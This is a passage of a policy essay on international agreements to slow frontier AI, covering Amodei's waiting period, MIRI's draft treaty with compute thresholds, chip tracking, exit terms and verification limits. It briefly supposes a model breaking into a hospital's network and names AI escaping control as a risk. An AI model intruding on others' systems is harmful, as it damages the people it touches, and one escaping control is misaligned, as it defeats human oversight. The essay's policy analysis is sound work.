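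Karpf (2026) shares this suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, although he welcomes regulation. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

The charge fits audits and compulsory testing better than it fits the waiting period, since a large company can pay for audits and tests more easily than a small one. A waiting period would set the leader back most, because it would apply only to a company with a much stronger model, and competitors could use the time to catch up. Investors don't seem to have expected Anthropic's own measures to cost it much. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

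*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply that companies should face both regulation and lawsuits, and that complying with the rules should not protect them in court. Mowshowitz agrees, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Lawsuits come after the harm, and a company can't pay damages larger than its own value.

Other critics say a slowdown would help China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the September essay, on the grounds that America had to stay ahead. Amodei shares part of this worry. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's answer is that the United States has enough of a lead to take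 reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways, such as export controls on chips.

That answer works only for delays shorter than the US lead over China, which Finke (2026) puts at around seven months in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The United States could delay automated research by two months and stay ahead even if China refused to adopt the same rule. It could not do so with a pause of several years, which Lifland thinks safety requires. He would have the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible to show China it was serious, and then negotiate. He too would hedge, but only after making that sacrifice. If China still insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

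### A draft agreement that covers development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what a full ban might contain. The institute wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions.

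The central rule limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data beforehand, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, when further training a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

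This agreement would stop developers altogether at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union asks them to notify it. Many models had already passed that limit by 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴.

Governments would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each government would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth at the time) into a declared facility. It would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Private owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models.

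The agreement would also restrict research that made training much more efficient, allowed models to be trained across scattered sites, or improved AI chips. Each government would punish violations at home. Members would deny chips to states that refused to join, and could move from sanctions to disrupting a project in one of those states if it came close to superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues cite the laser protocol as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology, but it isn't a very good one because it bans only use and transfer. They acknowledge that its wording isn't meant to stop anyone from testing a laser weapon or making one by accident. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which they borrow the challenge inspection, is a closer model.

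A government that joined the proposed agreement would have to give up systems its companies were already building, accept inspections, and impose domestic penalties for violations. No government has come close to accepting this, and Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist. The drawbacks they list include lost benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead, and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. They would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence facilities, which makes the agreement easier to accept, but a state that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of these facilities.

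### How such an agreement would end

A state is more likely to give up an option if it knows when it can regain it. Finke compared the exit terms of eight treaties or sets of treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most set only the treaty's duration and the terms on which a dissatisfied member can leave.

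That may be acceptable for germ weapons, which nobody expects to need again. Governments that limit AI would want its benefits later, so they need some way to decide when it is safe to proceed. Finke considers several:

- A fixed date is easy to check but says nothing about the risk, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race.
- A period without AI accidents would prove little, since accidents under the limits don't show what would happen without them. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident.
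- A council of experts might judge the risk well, but governments would dislike handing it the decision.

He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

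A member could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke based the period on how fast an outsider could catch up, since the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. Such a clause gives a hedging government some of the insurance it would otherwise seek in a secret programme. It also shortens breakout time for everyone, because the chips would still exist under the draft agreement and a member that left could begin a very large training run as soon as its notice expired.

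### What inspectors could and could not check

Verification of AI training works best when it targets large physical infrastructure. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power draw. They think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but are unsure about one with 1,000. One with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

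New chips are also fairly easy to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. China's own chip industry is a partial exception, and it is growing.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are used for. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so inspectors could require slow cables in a data centre whose owner claimed only to run models there. They could also measure its power use and repeat a sample of its declared work to check the results. For now they would need to do this in person, since owners could probably defeat remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into the chips to take another two to five years.

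Small-scale training is much harder to detect. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the agreement would leave unmonitored, could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit is workable because of that gap, but better algorithms would close it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations when the agreement began would need only 10²² a little over four years later, and anyone with sixteen H100s could train it in about a week without reporting it.

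The restrictions on research are the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and rewarding whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But models now do a growing share of the research, and an interview with a small team would not reveal what thousands of copies of a model had been trying out.

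Scher and colleagues also accept that nobody can stop people from using already published weights, so their agreement forbids only large amounts of further training. Fujimoto and Benz add that no measurement yet shows whether a model will cause harm, so counting chips and operations gives inspectors only a rough guide to the danger.

A company's use of a finished model is also hard to monitor. Scher and colleagues considered this less urgent in August 2025, because it wasn't obvious that the models of the time could advance superintelligence much by themselves. Companies have since come to rely on their models for research, so that assumption is out of date. Amodei's waiting period is much milder than a cap on training, but it would be harder for a foreign government to check, because an inspector would have to tell whether a model was writing code for its successor or for a customer. Evaluators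 with an employee's access might manage it, but few governments would give that access to a rival's officials. According to Hsiao, Amodei has conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

### Whether to start with a ban on use

If limits on development are hard to agree on and check, governments could start by banning certain uses, such as releasing a model above some level of capability or letting it act on other people's computers without permission. Such bans are easier to agree on, as the negotiators of the laser protocol found when they left out production.

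A ban on use also sets a standard. A company whose model broke into a hospital's network would find the incident harder to dismiss if governments had already forbidden such intrusions, just as Iraq found its use of gas hard to defend. The ban may widen later, too. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. Governments agreed to ban those in 1996.

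The main argument against starting with a partial ban is that it may remove the pressure for a better one. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A ban on releasing the strongest models might satisfy many of them, because the models they heard about would improve more slowly, but development and its dangers could continue as before inside the companies.

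Time is a more serious problem. States took 68 years to extend the ban on using gas to possessing it, and they have never widened the laser protocol. If the threefold yearly improvement continued for five years, developers would need less than half a percent of the computing for the same result. Governments would also have more chips to find with each year of delay. Scher and colleagues add that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, since afterwards they would need to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Fujimoto and Benz note that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

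These objections are strong against a ban that covers only release, but weaker against one that covers using models to build better models, because that would slow development from the first day. Governments could also widen a ban in stages, starting with what they can check first. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which states declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, but they warn that each stage would give anyone cheating more time to hide chips. Still, a ban on use that came with a register of large data centres would give governments some of the information they needed to extend it, which neither the Geneva Protocol nor the laser protocol did.
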